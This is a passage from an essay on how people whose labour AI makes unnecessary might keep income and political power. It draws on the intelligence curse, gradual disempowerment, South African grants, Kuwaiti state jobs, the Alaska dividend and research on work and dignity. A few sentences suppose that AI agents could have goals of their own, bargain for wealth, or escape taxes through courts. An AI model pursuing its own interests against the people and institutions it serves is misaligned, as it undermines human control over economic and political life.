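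This evidence may mean that oil money strengthens whoever already governs, including voters in a democracy. Norway had held free elections for generations before it found oil in 1969. Goldstein and Salib cite Norway as a country whose government stays responsive despite its oil, because it needs voters' consent and private companies' help to extract the oil. But most Norwegian adults work and pay high taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens to a democracy that no longer needs its people's labour.

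Dictators with oil differ greatly in how much they share with their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers of oil states spend on their people when they fear a movement that could overthrow them. Oman's rulers faced a serious rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s.

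### The argument that AI removes leverage

In December 2024, Rudolf Laine (writing as L Rudolf L) applied this reasoning to AI in the essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He argues that since the Industrial Revolution, states have competed by educating people and leaving them fairly free, because skilled and prosperous citizens made the state strong. If money can buy machines that do any job, states and companies lose this reason to care about people, while money becomes more useful to those who have it.

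In 2025 Laine and Luke Drago named this problem the *intelligence curse*, after the resource curse of oil states. A government that lived on taxes from a few AI companies would gain little by paying for schools or hospitals. Drago adds that a country which taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals. Oil states have to prepare for when the oil runs out or the world stops buying it, but a country with advanced AI would never need to rely on its people again.

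In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose power without anyone planning a coup. Companies and governments would replace people with AI because it works better, and each replacement would make them a little less dependent on human cooperation. The researchers accept that taxation could prevent starvation, but they worry more that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, who would then depend on decisions they could no longer influence.

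The Oxford economist Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that owners and workers have needed each other throughout history. If AI and humanoid robots ended this mutual dependence, elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. Leverage might also pass to AI companies, since a company whose AI did much of a country's thinking could cut off its service, with an effect like a national strike. Carvalho considers these outcomes unlikely but catastrophic. He thinks competition between AI companies would limit their power to cut off service, but would not keep elites dependent on everyone else.

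These arguments are persuasive about taxes and armies, since governments would clearly need fewer workers and soldiers. They are weaker about votes, because people can vote whether or not they are useful. The main disagreement is over whether their votes would continue to count.

### Elections as a commitment

Goldstein and Salib think governments would keep supporting people who have no labour to sell. They draw on the theory that the rich gave the poor the vote as a promise to share wealth that would last after the threat of revolt had passed. Taking the vote away would require either broad agreement to change the constitution or a coup, so voters could keep claiming a share even when they could no longer threaten revolt. This is a good answer to the claim that people without leverage get nothing, but elites can also make elections meaningless without abolishing them, and a coup becomes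 easier if nobody has to persuade an army.

Another argument is that rulers may still have something to fear. Future technology could put very destructive weapons within reach of ordinary citizens, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. AI agents might also have goals of their own and want a share of the wealth, so rulers might have to bargain with them too.

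I would not count on either to help Ruth, an advocate of the intelligence curse might say, and with some reason.

Rulers might spend the money on surveillance instead, because paying a million poor people would not stop the one who was still angry. Surveillance would lower *q* for everyone. AI agents that wanted a share would bargain for themselves.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. Hazem Beblawi, the economist who helped develop the theory of such states, applied it only where the income comes from abroad and few people are needed to collect it. Taxes on AI would come from citizens who own the AI, and they could refuse to pay or shut down production, just as workers can strike. But that would make the government dependent on the owners, whom Ruth needs it to tax. Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution would spread ownership, so the government would come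 to depend on many citizens. For that to work, redistribution has to start while most people still have enough power to demand it.

### Pensioners

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AIs to do the work while people live partly on taxes from it, much as pensioners now live on taxes from workers. He estimates that an American with a six-figure salary pays about a fifth of it to support old people. Few would give that much to a stranger out of affection. Workers pay because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse, though they might do either if the tax were 99 per cent. Patel therefore thinks people should keep AIs inside the existing system of law and property, on terms that make it worthwhile for the AIs to stay.

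Kulveit answered that such a system lasts only if people keep a great deal of political influence, and that few or no groups have kept their political power after losing all their economic power. European aristocrats, for example, lost both. Another reader replied to Patel that AIs could escape the tax legally, by going to court or getting the system changed.

Pensioners are a partial exception to Kulveit's rule, since they produce little but receive a large part of the budget. However, they have advantages that Ruth lacks. Nearly every taxpayer has parents and expects to grow old. Older Americans also vote at higher rates than the young and own a large share of the country's wealth, so they still have economic power.

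Many people also think that pensioners have paid for their pensions, although the first pensioners had paid very little. Ida May Fuller, who received the first monthly Social Security payment in 1940, had paid $24.75 in contributions and collected nearly $22,900 before she died. Taxpayers accepted this partly because they expected to receive pensions themselves. Workers who fear losing their jobs might support payments to people with no labour to sell because they might need the payments too, but the owners of machines would not have that reason.

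### Keeping a payment and creating one

Barnett and colleagues expect governments to become more generous as machines take over human work. They have an interest in this prediction because they work for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. But they are right that countries, as they grew richer, spent a rising share of output on the people for whom work was hardest, such as the old and the disabled, and stopped sending children to work. Barnett and colleagues also argue that if the rich had as much political power as people think, they would have abolished progressive taxes long ago.

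Social spending kept rising while top tax rates fell, so much of the money must have come from ordinary people's wages and purchases. This makes the trend less reassuring, because it is much stronger evidence that workers will support one another through the state than that owners will support people who don't work for them.

Governments seem to find it hard to take away benefits that people already have. The political scientist Paul Pierson found in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut much less than they had hoped, because the people who relied on large programmes defended them. Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security turned older Americans into unusually active voters by giving them an income to protect and the time to take part in politics.

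A new payment has no established defenders at first. The larger American child tax credit of 2021 reached millions of families who could vote, but Congress let it lapse after a year. Ruth has more to worry about than those parents did, because existing programmes offer very little to healthy adults without children and she would need voters to create a new one.

If a support programme began while most people still had jobs, it would have years to gain defenders before owners could do without workers. If it began after most people had lost their jobs, far more people would vote for it, but those without jobs could no longer strike, and any general strike in their support would depend on the few workers employers still needed.

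## Places where many people's labour is already unwanted

South Africa has paid healthy adults without work since 2020, with one short break, whereas the US Congress let its payment to parents lapse after a year. About 13 million people in South Africa want a job and don't have one. Elsewhere, oil money supports people regardless of what a market would pay them. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia offer their citizens state jobs and cheap services, and Alaska sends nearly every resident a yearly dividend.

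### South Africa's relief grant

In the third quarter of 2026, 8.6 million South Africans were unemployed and 16.8 million had jobs, which put the unemployment rate at 33.7 per cent, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). Among people aged 15 to 34 the rate was 47.3 per cent. Another 3.7 million had stopped looking for work because they were discouraged. Counting them and others on the edge of the labour market raises the rate to 44 per cent. Employment grew by 101,000 in the quarter, but the labour force grew by 198,000.

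Some of these people could probably find work at a lower wage. Economists disagree about how many, and about how much to blame minimum wages, the poor schools that apartheid left behind, or the distance between townships and employers. Whatever the cause, employers don't offer these people a wage they can live on.

About 26.2 million people, 40 per cent of South Africans, receive a social grant from the state (Damons 2026, *South Africa*), up from 12 million in 2006. Grants cost just under R290 billion (rand) a year and took 3.6 per cent of national output in 2025/26. The old-age grant is R2,400 a month, or roughly $140, and the child support grant is R580.

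Until 2020, South Africa paid no social grant to healthy adults of working age. A jobless man of 40 had to live on his mother's pension or his children's grants. American law leaves out the same group, but far more people are in that position in South Africa. Schutters (2026), in *Treasury faces major obstacles on road to social grant reform*, says that South Africa is technically not a welfare state, because it lacks universal protection and strong support for the unemployed.

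The government filled part of the gap during the pandemic with the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 a month, or roughly $20. That is less than half the official food poverty line of about R800 in 2024. Some 8 million people receive the grant, which costs about R36 billion a year, or around 0.5 per cent of output. Applicants must have less than R624 a month, which was the food poverty line in 2021.

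The government let the grant end in April 2021. In July, more than 350 people died in riots and looting after the former president Jacob Zuma went to prison. President Cyril Ramaphosa brought the grant back before the end of the month. The sequence fits the theory that governments pay people to prevent revolt, but it isn't proof, because campaigners had been pressing for the grant's return and a new wave of Covid had just closed many businesses.

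Since then the government has extended the grant repeatedly, most recently to March 2028, but has raised it only once, by R20. Recipients can vote, which may help to explain why no government has abolished it, but rising prices have still reduced its value.

They have also gone to court. The constitution gives everyone a right of access to social security, including assistance for those who can't support themselves, and requires the state to achieve this gradually within its available resources. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the grant's rules unconstitutional. Judge Leonard Twala ordered the government to accept applications in person as well as online, and to raise the grant and the income limit progressively. Campaigners say that database checks wrongly exclude a third of applicants and that officials reject 99 per cent of appeals (Roberts 2026, *SRD grant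 battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

The government appealed. *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) describes the hearing in August 2026. The Treasury's lawyer said that the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, a third to a half of what all grants cost now. He argued that the state could not afford this and that the High Court should not direct state spending. A lawyer for the grants agency warned of "administrative paralysis" if staff had to process applications that computers now handle. One of the judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at the agency's offices. The court has not yet ruled.

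Nobody in this dispute denies, as Malthus did, that jobless adults have a right to some support. They disagree about how much support the words "available resources" require. That limit matters in South Africa, which produces about R120,000 (some $7,000) per person each year. A country several times richer would find it much harder to argue, at least in court, that it could not afford the support.

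The plan to replace the relief grant with a permanent basic income has moved slowly. Cabinet returned a draft in November 2024 and asked for stronger links between income support and employment. Ramaphosa promised in early 2026 to make the grant permanent and turn it into a "livelihoods" grant, but the finance minister didn't mention this in his October budget statement (GroundUp, *South Africa*, 2026). In November the social development department said that its policy was ready. The Treasury, however, had insisted on waiting for the court ruling on the relief grant, and still doubted that the country could afford the policy in the long run (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026). Parliament funds the relief grant a year at a time, whereas a basic income would be a permanent item in the budget.

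Cabinet wants to tie the money to employment. Training and job placement can help one person get a job ahead of another, but there are 8.6 million people in the queue and only 100,000 new jobs in a good quarter, so most of them would still be waiting in ten years.

### Ferguson's rightful share

The American anthropologist James Ferguson sees these grants as the beginning of a different way to distribute income. The publisher's summary of his book *Give a Man a Fish* (2015) cites the success of southern African grants in reducing poverty amid mass unemployment as a reason to rethink capitalism. Ferguson's central idea is that people without work should claim a *rightful share* of the national wealth as its owners, without having to earn the money or ask for help.

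Ferguson sets out the case in *Redistribution of What?* (2024). South African politicians usually discuss past injustice in terms of land, because white settlers took it. But farming produced only about 2.5 per cent of the country's output in 2021, and about two thirds of the people live in towns. He argues that dividing up the farms is "not nearly radical enough", since it would leave almost the whole economy untouched.

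Ferguson's alternative starts from a question that the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin raised in the 1890s, which is why people produce far more than their great-grandparents did without working harder. They have inherited machines, knowledge and institutions that earlier generations built, often under compulsion. South African mines, for example, relied on migrant labourers and on the unpaid work of the women who kept their rural homes going. Ferguson concludes that this productive system belongs to everyone who inherits it, so everyone should receive part of what it produces. Campaigners for a basic income in Namibia have made the same argument, saying that citizens own the country and its minerals and ought to share in the proceeds.

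This would give Ruth, the packer whom robots replaced, a claim that doesn't depend on her usefulness, her good behaviour or the owners' fear of her. It would also cover more than Paine's ground rent, because it includes the robots as well as the land under the warehouse.

Ferguson asks only that people first accept the principle that every South African is a co-owner, and he leaves the amount each person can claim to politics. The Treasury could therefore accept the principle and still offer R370. The existing grants also don't work like an owner's dividend. A shareholder still gets her dividend if she has R700 in the bank, but the relief grant goes only to people who can prove that they have almost nothing.

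A harder problem is who counts as an heir. Many of the men who mined South Africa's gold came from Mozambique, Lesotho and Malawi. If suffering and labour create the inheritance, their grandchildren have as good a claim to it as anyone in Johannesburg. Ferguson describes the apparatus of production as worldwide, yet the campaigns he supports ask for payments to citizens. His argument seems to imply a global dividend, which no government is offering.

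*Labour, laziness and distribution*, an ethnographic study of an informal settlement in South Africa, looks at why unemployed people there still tie income to work.

### State jobs in the Gulf

Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens and more than 3 million foreign residents. Most of its private employers hire foreigners, many from South Asia and Egypt, who will work for a few hundred dollars a month. On an open market, a Kuwaiti without special skills would have to accept similar pay. Instead, more than four fifths of Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state, for an average of around 1,500 dinars a month, or nearly $5,000. Citizens also get almost free electricity, interest-free housing loans, and free health care and schooling. Salaries and subsidies take up about four fifths of the government's budget, and oil provides most of its revenue.

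Part of such a salary is a transfer. If a clerk's work is worth 400 dinars and the ministry pays her 1,500, she receives a grant of 1,100 dinars on condition that she turns up. The government checks attendance by fingerprint. Unlike a South African on the relief grant, she has a title and a place to go in the morning, and nobody asks to see her bank statement. The drawbacks are that thousands of people spend their days on work that hardly matters, and that few Kuwaitis have reason to learn the skills that private companies would pay for.

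Foreign workers get none of this. Their right to live in Kuwait generally depends on a sponsoring employer, so a labourer whose work nobody wants must find another sponsor or go home. Unemployment among foreigners stays low because the unemployed leave the country and are no longer counted. About 100,000 stateless people known as Bidoon, many from families that have lived in Kuwait for generations, also lack the full benefits of citizenship.

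The political scientist Michael Herb argued in *The Wages of Oil* (2014) that Kuwaitis owed much of this to their elected parliament, which had more power than any other in the Gulf and used it to defend public jobs. Rulers in the United Arab Emirates faced no such parliament and built a more varied economy on foreign labour. In May 2024 Kuwait's emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. His government then began to revoke the citizenship of people it said had no right to it. By mid-2025 tens of thousands had lost their citizenship, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. Officials promised that those women would keep their benefits, which now depend on that promise rather than on nationality.

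Such benefits can rise and fall with the ruler's fears and income, as they have in Saudi Arabia. As uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, salaries and jobs, including 60,000 posts in the interior ministry. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, the government, which faces no national elections, stopped a monthly allowance for state employees and tripled the sales tax to 15 per cent.

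### The Alaska dividend

Alaska's voters amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into an investment fund. Since 1982 the state has paid part of the fund's earnings to almost everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. The first dividend was $1,000 per person, and the 2015 dividend was $2,072, or more than $8,000 for a family of four.

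Alaska's dividend is too small to live on, and most adults there work. It is useful mainly as a test of whether unconditional money makes people stop working. Jones and Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), compared Alaska with a weighted mixture of other states whose employment had followed the same path before payments began in 1982. Afterwards, the share of Alaskans with a job was no lower than in the mixture, but the share in part-time work was about 1.8 percentage points higher. Some people probably cut their hours, while others found work because recipients spent the money in local shops and restaurants. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer later studied the months after each payment and found that work fell by less than 1 per cent for every $1,000 paid per person.

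This is evidence that a modest payment wouldn't lead people to quit their jobs in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence about a payment large enough to replace a wage, and it can't show what happens where there are no jobs to quit.

The dividend's political history is less encouraging. It has been cut even though every resident receives it and every adult citizen can vote. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters refused to let politicians spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But oil revenue fell sharply after 2014, and Alaska has had no income tax since 1980. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for the dividend, cutting it to $1,022. A state senator sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature must approve the payment each year like any other spending. The legislature has ignored the old formula ever since. The dividend for 2025 was $1,000,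 while the formula would have given more than $3,500.

Cutting Alaska's dividend works like taxing everyone the same amount. A family of four that loses $4,000 gives up 20% of its income if it earns $20,000, but only 2% if it earns $200,000. Legislators could have raised the same money through an income tax, which would have cost the poorer family almost nothing, but wealthier Alaskans preferred a smaller dividend.

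| | South African relief grant | Kuwaiti state job | Alaska dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly value as a share of output per resident | 4% | Nearly 200% | 1% |
| Recipients as a share of residents | 13% | 8% | Over 80% |
| Source of the money | General taxes | Oil | Earnings on past oil revenue |
| Main condition | Almost no income | Citizenship | A year's residence |
| Recipients' vote | Yes | No parliament since 2024 | Yes |

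Kuwait pays by far the most, and its people now have the least say. It can pay so much because it has a great deal of oil for each citizen and shares the money with only a minority of residents. In South Africa and Alaska, votes have helped to keep the payments going but haven't protected their value. Alaska is the more worrying case for Goldstein and Salib's view that elections will secure a share for people without work. Recipients there were an overwhelming majority in a working democracy, and they still lost more than two thirds of what the law had promised them.

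### The world's poorest people

All these people at least belong to the state that pays them, but most of the world's poorest people live in countries with little to share and have no claim on the governments of richer ones. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3 a day, a proportion unchanged since 2019. If poverty had gone on falling as it did between 2000 and 2013, 243 million fewer people would be living below that line. Another 2.9 billion live on between $3 and $8.30 a day.

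More than half of the extremely poor live in just nine countries. The World Bank's *WBG Poverty and Inequality Update Fall 2025* (2025) puts 71 per cent of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and 451 million in countries the Bank classes as fragile or at war. In *Extreme Poverty* (2026), Mahler says over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising.

The number of extremely poor people has fallen from about 2.3 billion in 1990, mainly because East and South Asia grew quickly. The decline is stalling because relatively few people there are still under the poverty line. In its overview of poverty, the World Bank attributes the slowdown of the past decade to weak growth, debt, the pandemic, conflict and extreme weather, all of which have hit the poorest countries hardest. Population growth also raises the number of poor people. If half of a country's 100 million people are poor,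 its incomes stagnate and its population grows by 2.5 per cent a year, it will have 64 million poor people after ten years, up from 50 million.

If growth continues at the rates of the past decade, the World Bank expects both the number and the proportion of extremely poor people to be higher in 2030 than today. The United Nations' *No poverty* gives a slightly more hopeful forecast, with about 9 per cent of people in extreme poverty in 2030. It also shows that few governments could act as South Africa's has, since only 16.7 per cent of the world's unemployed people receive any social protection.

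Most of the extremely poor work. Adults in poor households are only 6 percentage points less likely to have a job than other adults, but they earn far less per household member, often on a small farm or a street stall. The World Bank calculates that getting more of them into work would cut extreme poverty by a fifth, while paying them what similar workers earn elsewhere in the economy would cut it by nearly half. Their labour has value, but few tools, poor roads and poor customers keep their earnings low. Nearly all these households own nothing productive except their ability to work, so they would have nothing to fall back on if its price dropped.

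### Factories for export

Poor countries have usually found a use for unwanted labour by making goods for richer ones. If sewing a shirt takes half an hour, the work costs 50 cents in a city where wages are $1 an hour and $10 where they are $20. Even after paying an extra $1 for shipping, a shop in the richer country saves $8.50 by importing the shirt. The poor country's workers get jobs that pay more than farming, their employers learn to run a factory and meet deadlines, and some firms move on to shoes, then radios, then cars. Britain began with textiles in the eighteenth century, and Japan, South Korea and China did so later. Countries that started later have grown richer faster, because they could import machines and expertise and sell to customers who were already rich.

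As a country gets richer, the share of its workers in manufacturing first rises and then falls. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik used data on 42 countries since the middle of the twentieth century and found that the fall now begins at a lower income. The share peaked in Britain, Sweden and Italy when output per head was around $14,000 in 1990 prices. India and many African countries seem to have peaked at about $700. Across the whole sample, countries that industrialised after 1990 peaked at roughly 40 per cent of the income of earlier ones, and with a smaller share of workers in manufacturing.

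Rodrik puts most of the blame on trade and technology together. Machines cut the cost of manufactured goods in rich countries, and Chinese factories cut it further. Countries that opened their markets without being competitive manufacturers had to accept the lower prices, and their factories closed or never opened. Asian exporters largely escaped these losses. Most of the jobs lost belonged to less skilled workers, who had gained most from factories in the past.

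However, Kruse, Mensah, Sen and de Vries found in *A Manufacturing (Re)naissance?* (2023) that manufacturing's share of employment had risen again in many African countries since the 2000s. Most of the new jobs, though, were in small, unregistered workshops that sell to local customers, and few such workshops grow into exporters. Ferguson and Li, in *Beyond the "Proper Job"* (2018), reject the idea that every country is moving from farming to steady wage work.

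In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered what AI would add to this problem. Poor countries compete in world markets mainly with cheap labour and natural resources. A technology that saves labour makes their main export less valuable, even if it makes the world as a whole richer. Suppose a country sells 100 million shirts a year at $5, and robots elsewhere push the price down to $3. If it still sells the same number, its export income falls from $500 million to $300 million, and foreign shoppers save the $200 million difference. A government could tax its own shoppers to compensate its own garment workers, but no government has authority over both shoppers in Ohio and garment workers in Bangladesh.

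*We may miss the sweatshops* (The Argument, 2026) argues that if a robot near the shop can sew a shirt for 40 cents, a distant factory can't compete even if its staff work for nothing, because shipping alone costs $1. Yoga teachers may keep their jobs because customers like human contact, but hardly anyone buys socks because of who made them. Poor countries could still sell minerals, but whoever controlled the government could collect the money without needing workers, which would make a coup more tempting. Rich countries might also stop admitting immigrants, since the best argument for admitting them has been that employers need them.

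A reader of the essay asked for evidence that robots will undercut the world's cheapest workers, and the record so far supports his doubts. Machines struggle to handle cloth because it stretches and folds. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States from 2016, then closed both within a few years and moved some of the technology to suppliers in Asia. Those failures are weak evidence about robots that run on much better AI, but they show that low-wage factory work can outlast confident forecasts of its end. The essay also acknowledges that cheap AI could bring expert advice, teaching and medicine to places that have never had enough of them, and might let poor countries build industries for their own customers. Another reader suggested that villages could pool their money for a few robots and buy more with the proceeds, but they would still need land, energy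 and someone to buy what the robots made.

### Transfers without a vote

A farmer in Malawi has no vote in the United States or Germany. If the world were one democracy, the poor would be in a strong position. Nearly half of humanity lives on less than $8.30 a day, so the median voter would live on only a little more than that and, by Meltzer and Richard's reasoning, would vote for heavy taxes on the rich.

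The European Union, the nearest thing to such a democracy, supports the point. Its budget is roughly 1 per cent of its members' income, and for decades it has spent about a third of that on helping poorer regions. Poorer members have seats in the institutions that approve the budget, and richer members want access to their markets. Outside arrangements of that kind, *We may miss the sweatshops* is right that there is little precedent for large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones.

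Aid has become less secure since 2025. The United States cancelled most of its aid programmes early that year. Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence, and France and Germany also made cuts. In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected that aid would fall by 9 to 17 per cent that year, after a fall of 9 per cent in 2024. None of these countries had become poorer, but their governments wanted the money for other things.

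Migrants sent about $685 billion home to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, some three times all official aid. This money comes from wages, so if rich countries stopped needing foreign nurses, builders and cleaners, it would shrink at the same time as the factories closed.

That leaves voluntary giving, which Rudolf Laine thinks could be enough if growth were fast. His figure of $500,000 for everyone on Earth required American billionaires' wealth to double sixteen times, but ending extreme poverty would take far fewer doublings. Today, 1 per cent of that wealth would be about $60 billion, or $75 for each extremely poor person. Giving each of them $3 a day would cost about $900 billion a year, which billionaires could cover after four doublings by giving 1 per cent of their wealth annually. Fewer doublings would be enough in practice, because a dollar buys more in poor countries.

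The wait then depends on how long wealth takes to double. Four doublings would take four years if wealth doubled every year, but about forty if it grew by 7 per cent a year, which is longer than many of today's poor will live. The calculation also assumes that donors keep giving the same share as they get richer, which the governments of rich countries have just declined to do. A falling share would hardly matter at Laine's extreme rates of growth. If it fell by a fifth with every doubling, the gift after sixteen doublings would still be about $14,000 a person. With slower growth, a falling share could keep hundreds of millions of people waiting for decades.

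## Dignity and public sympathy without paid work

Many people would rather be a clerk in a Kuwaiti ministry than receive South Africa's relief grant, even if both paid the same. A common explanation is that work gives people dignity and a cheque doesn't, but "dignity" can mean at least three things, and someone who loses a job doesn't lose all of them.

### Three meanings of dignity

Dignity can mean a worth that people have whether or not they are useful. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave this idea its best-known form in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wrote that everything has either a price, meaning that something of equal value can replace it, or a dignity, meaning that nothing can. He listed skill and diligence at work among the things with a market price. Robots have cut the price of Ruth's packing, but on Kant's view her dignity does not depend on that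 price.

Kant tied dignity to the capacity for moral choice, which leaves the status of a woman with a severe intellectual disability unclear. Catholic teaching avoids this problem by giving dignity to every human being as a creature of God. In *Centesimus Annus* (1991), an encyclical (a teaching letter from the pope), John Paul II wrote that many human needs "find no place on the market", and that people are due something simply because they are human, before any fair exchange. He thought that perhaps most people lacked the means to take part in modern production, and that economic growth left them out even where nobody exploited them. He wanted to help them gain skills and "enter the circle of exchange", but this helps only if someone will trade with them. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

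Dignity can also mean having the respect of others. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith counted a linen shirt among the necessities of life, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. In most of the Europe of his day, even a day labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without one, because people would have assumed that only very bad conduct could have made him so poor. What people need to avoid this kind of shame depends on what those around them have. If Ruth's minimum income stayed at $15,000 while the average rose to $150,000, she would have enough to eat but might well be unable to afford things that others considered necessary for a respectable life.

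The German philosopher Axel Honneth, in *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), separated respect, which people get by having the same legal rights as everyone else, from esteem, which they get for particular achievements. A state can grant respect by law but not esteem, which people in modern societies give largely for success at work.

Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher, worried that help could lower someone's standing. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) she attacked theories that would compensate people for having few talents. She imagined officials sending a letter with the cheque to explain that "other people don't value what little you have to offer". She thought anyone who wrote such a letter would be acting out of pity, and so looking down on the person they were helping. She argued instead that citizens owe one another whatever they need to live as equals. But she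 expected most healthy adults to earn their income by filling some role in the division of labour. She counted caring for relatives as such a role, so her view covers Tom, who looks after his daughter, better than it covers Ruth.

Finally, some people use "dignity" for the self-respect that comes from contributing something others need. Ruth might get this without a wage, by volunteering or bringing up a grandchild. But a wage is good evidence that someone wants what you do, because strangers don't usually pay for things they don't want. The social theorist Jon Elster argued in 1988 that jobs a government creates purely to give people self-respect will fail to do so, because the workers will know that nobody needs what they make.

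A government can honour the first kind of dignity and still damage the second. An English law of 1697 required people on parish relief to wear a badge with the letter P on the shoulder. The parish accepted a duty to keep paupers alive but marked them out to everyone they met. The British philosopher Jonathan Wolff argued in 1998 that modern benefit rules can force claimants into what he called "shameful revelation". To claim unemployment benefit when jobs are plentiful, a person has to convince an official, and perhaps herself, that she looked for work and nobody would hire her.

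Kant also saw that charity could humiliate the poor, and he advised donors to behave as if they were only giving them what was due to them. If the state paid Ruth and the owner of her old warehouse the same sum every month, without asking either of them any questions, it would spare her that humiliation, but she would still have to find some way of being useful to other people.

### What people lose with a job

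The classic evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied it soon afterwards, and they published the results in 1933. In about three quarters of the 478 families, nobody had a job. The researchers recorded what people ate, asked them to write down what they did each hour, and timed them as they walked along the main street.

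The villagers read less once they had unlimited free time. They borrowed about half as many books from the workers' library in 1931 as in 1929, although the library had stopped charging. The men walked slowly, stopped often and could hardly say how they had spent the day. The women still had households to run, and the researchers described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. Even so, one woman missed the factory for more than its wages. She told the researchers, "Stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive."

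The families in Marienthal were also very poor. Those the researchers classed as unbroken had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, while those they classed as apathetic had 19. The study therefore can't show how much of the harm came from losing work and how much from losing money.

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of work and income with an experiment in Bangladesh's Rohingya refugee camps. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people who fled mass killings in Myanmar in 2017 and have no legal right to work in Bangladesh. The researchers recruited 745 adults who had not worked in the previous two weeks and randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks. The first group got 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a short survey. The second got 450 taka, more than twice the average participant's savings, for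 the same survey.

The third group also got about 450 taka a week, but they earned it by working three days a week. On each working day they walked around their part of the camp four times and recorded on a picture sheet what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours.

An index of psychological wellbeing, which combined measures such as depression, stress and self-worth, rose by 0.21 among the workers compared with the first group. It rose by only 0.06 among those who got the cash alone, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Cash did make people more satisfied with their lives, but the workers were also 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. After the eight weeks, 69 per cent of the workers were willing to work another week for nothing, and most of those turned down 200 taka for an easier task to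 do so.

The workers felt more valuable to their families than the people who only got cash did. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that company or the task's usefulness to the community made a difference, though they could not test these explanations directly. Their result is a problem for Elster, because the job did people good even though the researchers had invented it for the experiment. He could reply that the workers believed in the job, since the researchers had told them that aid agencies needed the information.

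The experiment also has limits as evidence about rich countries. It lasted two months, the job was part-time, and 78 per cent of the participants met the usual screening threshold for depression before the experiment began. In the 2021 version of the paper by Hussam and colleagues, the benefits were concentrated among men.

### How much pay would replace a job

In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked people in richer places what they would need in order to give up work. The paper came out in November with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. In June and July 2026, the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The Indian respondents answered online and were unusually urban and educated.

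In Jacobs's model, a worker will quit for a guaranteed income of T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α. M is her salary, N_W is everything else she values about working, N_NW is what she would value about life without the job, and α converts the difference into money. Suppose Rosa, a baker, earns $40,000, values the company at work and her pride in her bread at $5,000, and would value the time with her daughter at $12,000. She would quit for $33,000.

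The survey asked workers whether they would leave their job for a guaranteed lifetime income, with offers rising from 60 to 120 per cent of their salary. Just over half would have left at 80 per cent and about three quarters at 100 per cent, but 20 per cent refused even 120 per cent. Low earners were about as likely to refuse as high earners. Jacobs also sorted 6,224 of the respondents by their main reason for valuing work.

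| Main reason for valuing work | Share of workers | Median share of salary needed to quit | Refused 120% | Would look for paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Purpose, learning or helping society | 33% | 90% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Company | 23% | 80% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

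Jacobs tested whether people who value work for more than its pay would want more money to give it up. People who work for a sense of purpose clearly did. People who work for company were slightly more likely than those who work for pay to refuse every offer, but the median price was the same for both groups. People who work for status would leave for less than anyone else.

The second hypothesis was that people who care about status would look for new work or useful activity instead of pure leisure. The survey supports this, since 79 per cent of those who work for the pay would choose rest, hobbies or travel, while the other groups were more drawn to paid work. It also suggests why people who care about status would quit for so small a guaranteed income. They would use the money to find a better job or start a business, but this strategy works only while there are better jobs to find.

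The third prediction was that people who value work for more than pay would worry most about AI and have the strongest political reactions to it. The results were mixed. Those who work for pay had the gloomiest view of what AI would do to politics. People who expected AI to replace them personally were, on average, less gloomy about its political effects than others. The three groups that value work for more than pay reacted more strongly than the pay group only among people who expected AI to damage jobs across their industry. Jacobs presents this as tentative, and the survey can't show whether fear of AI changes people's politics or the reverse.

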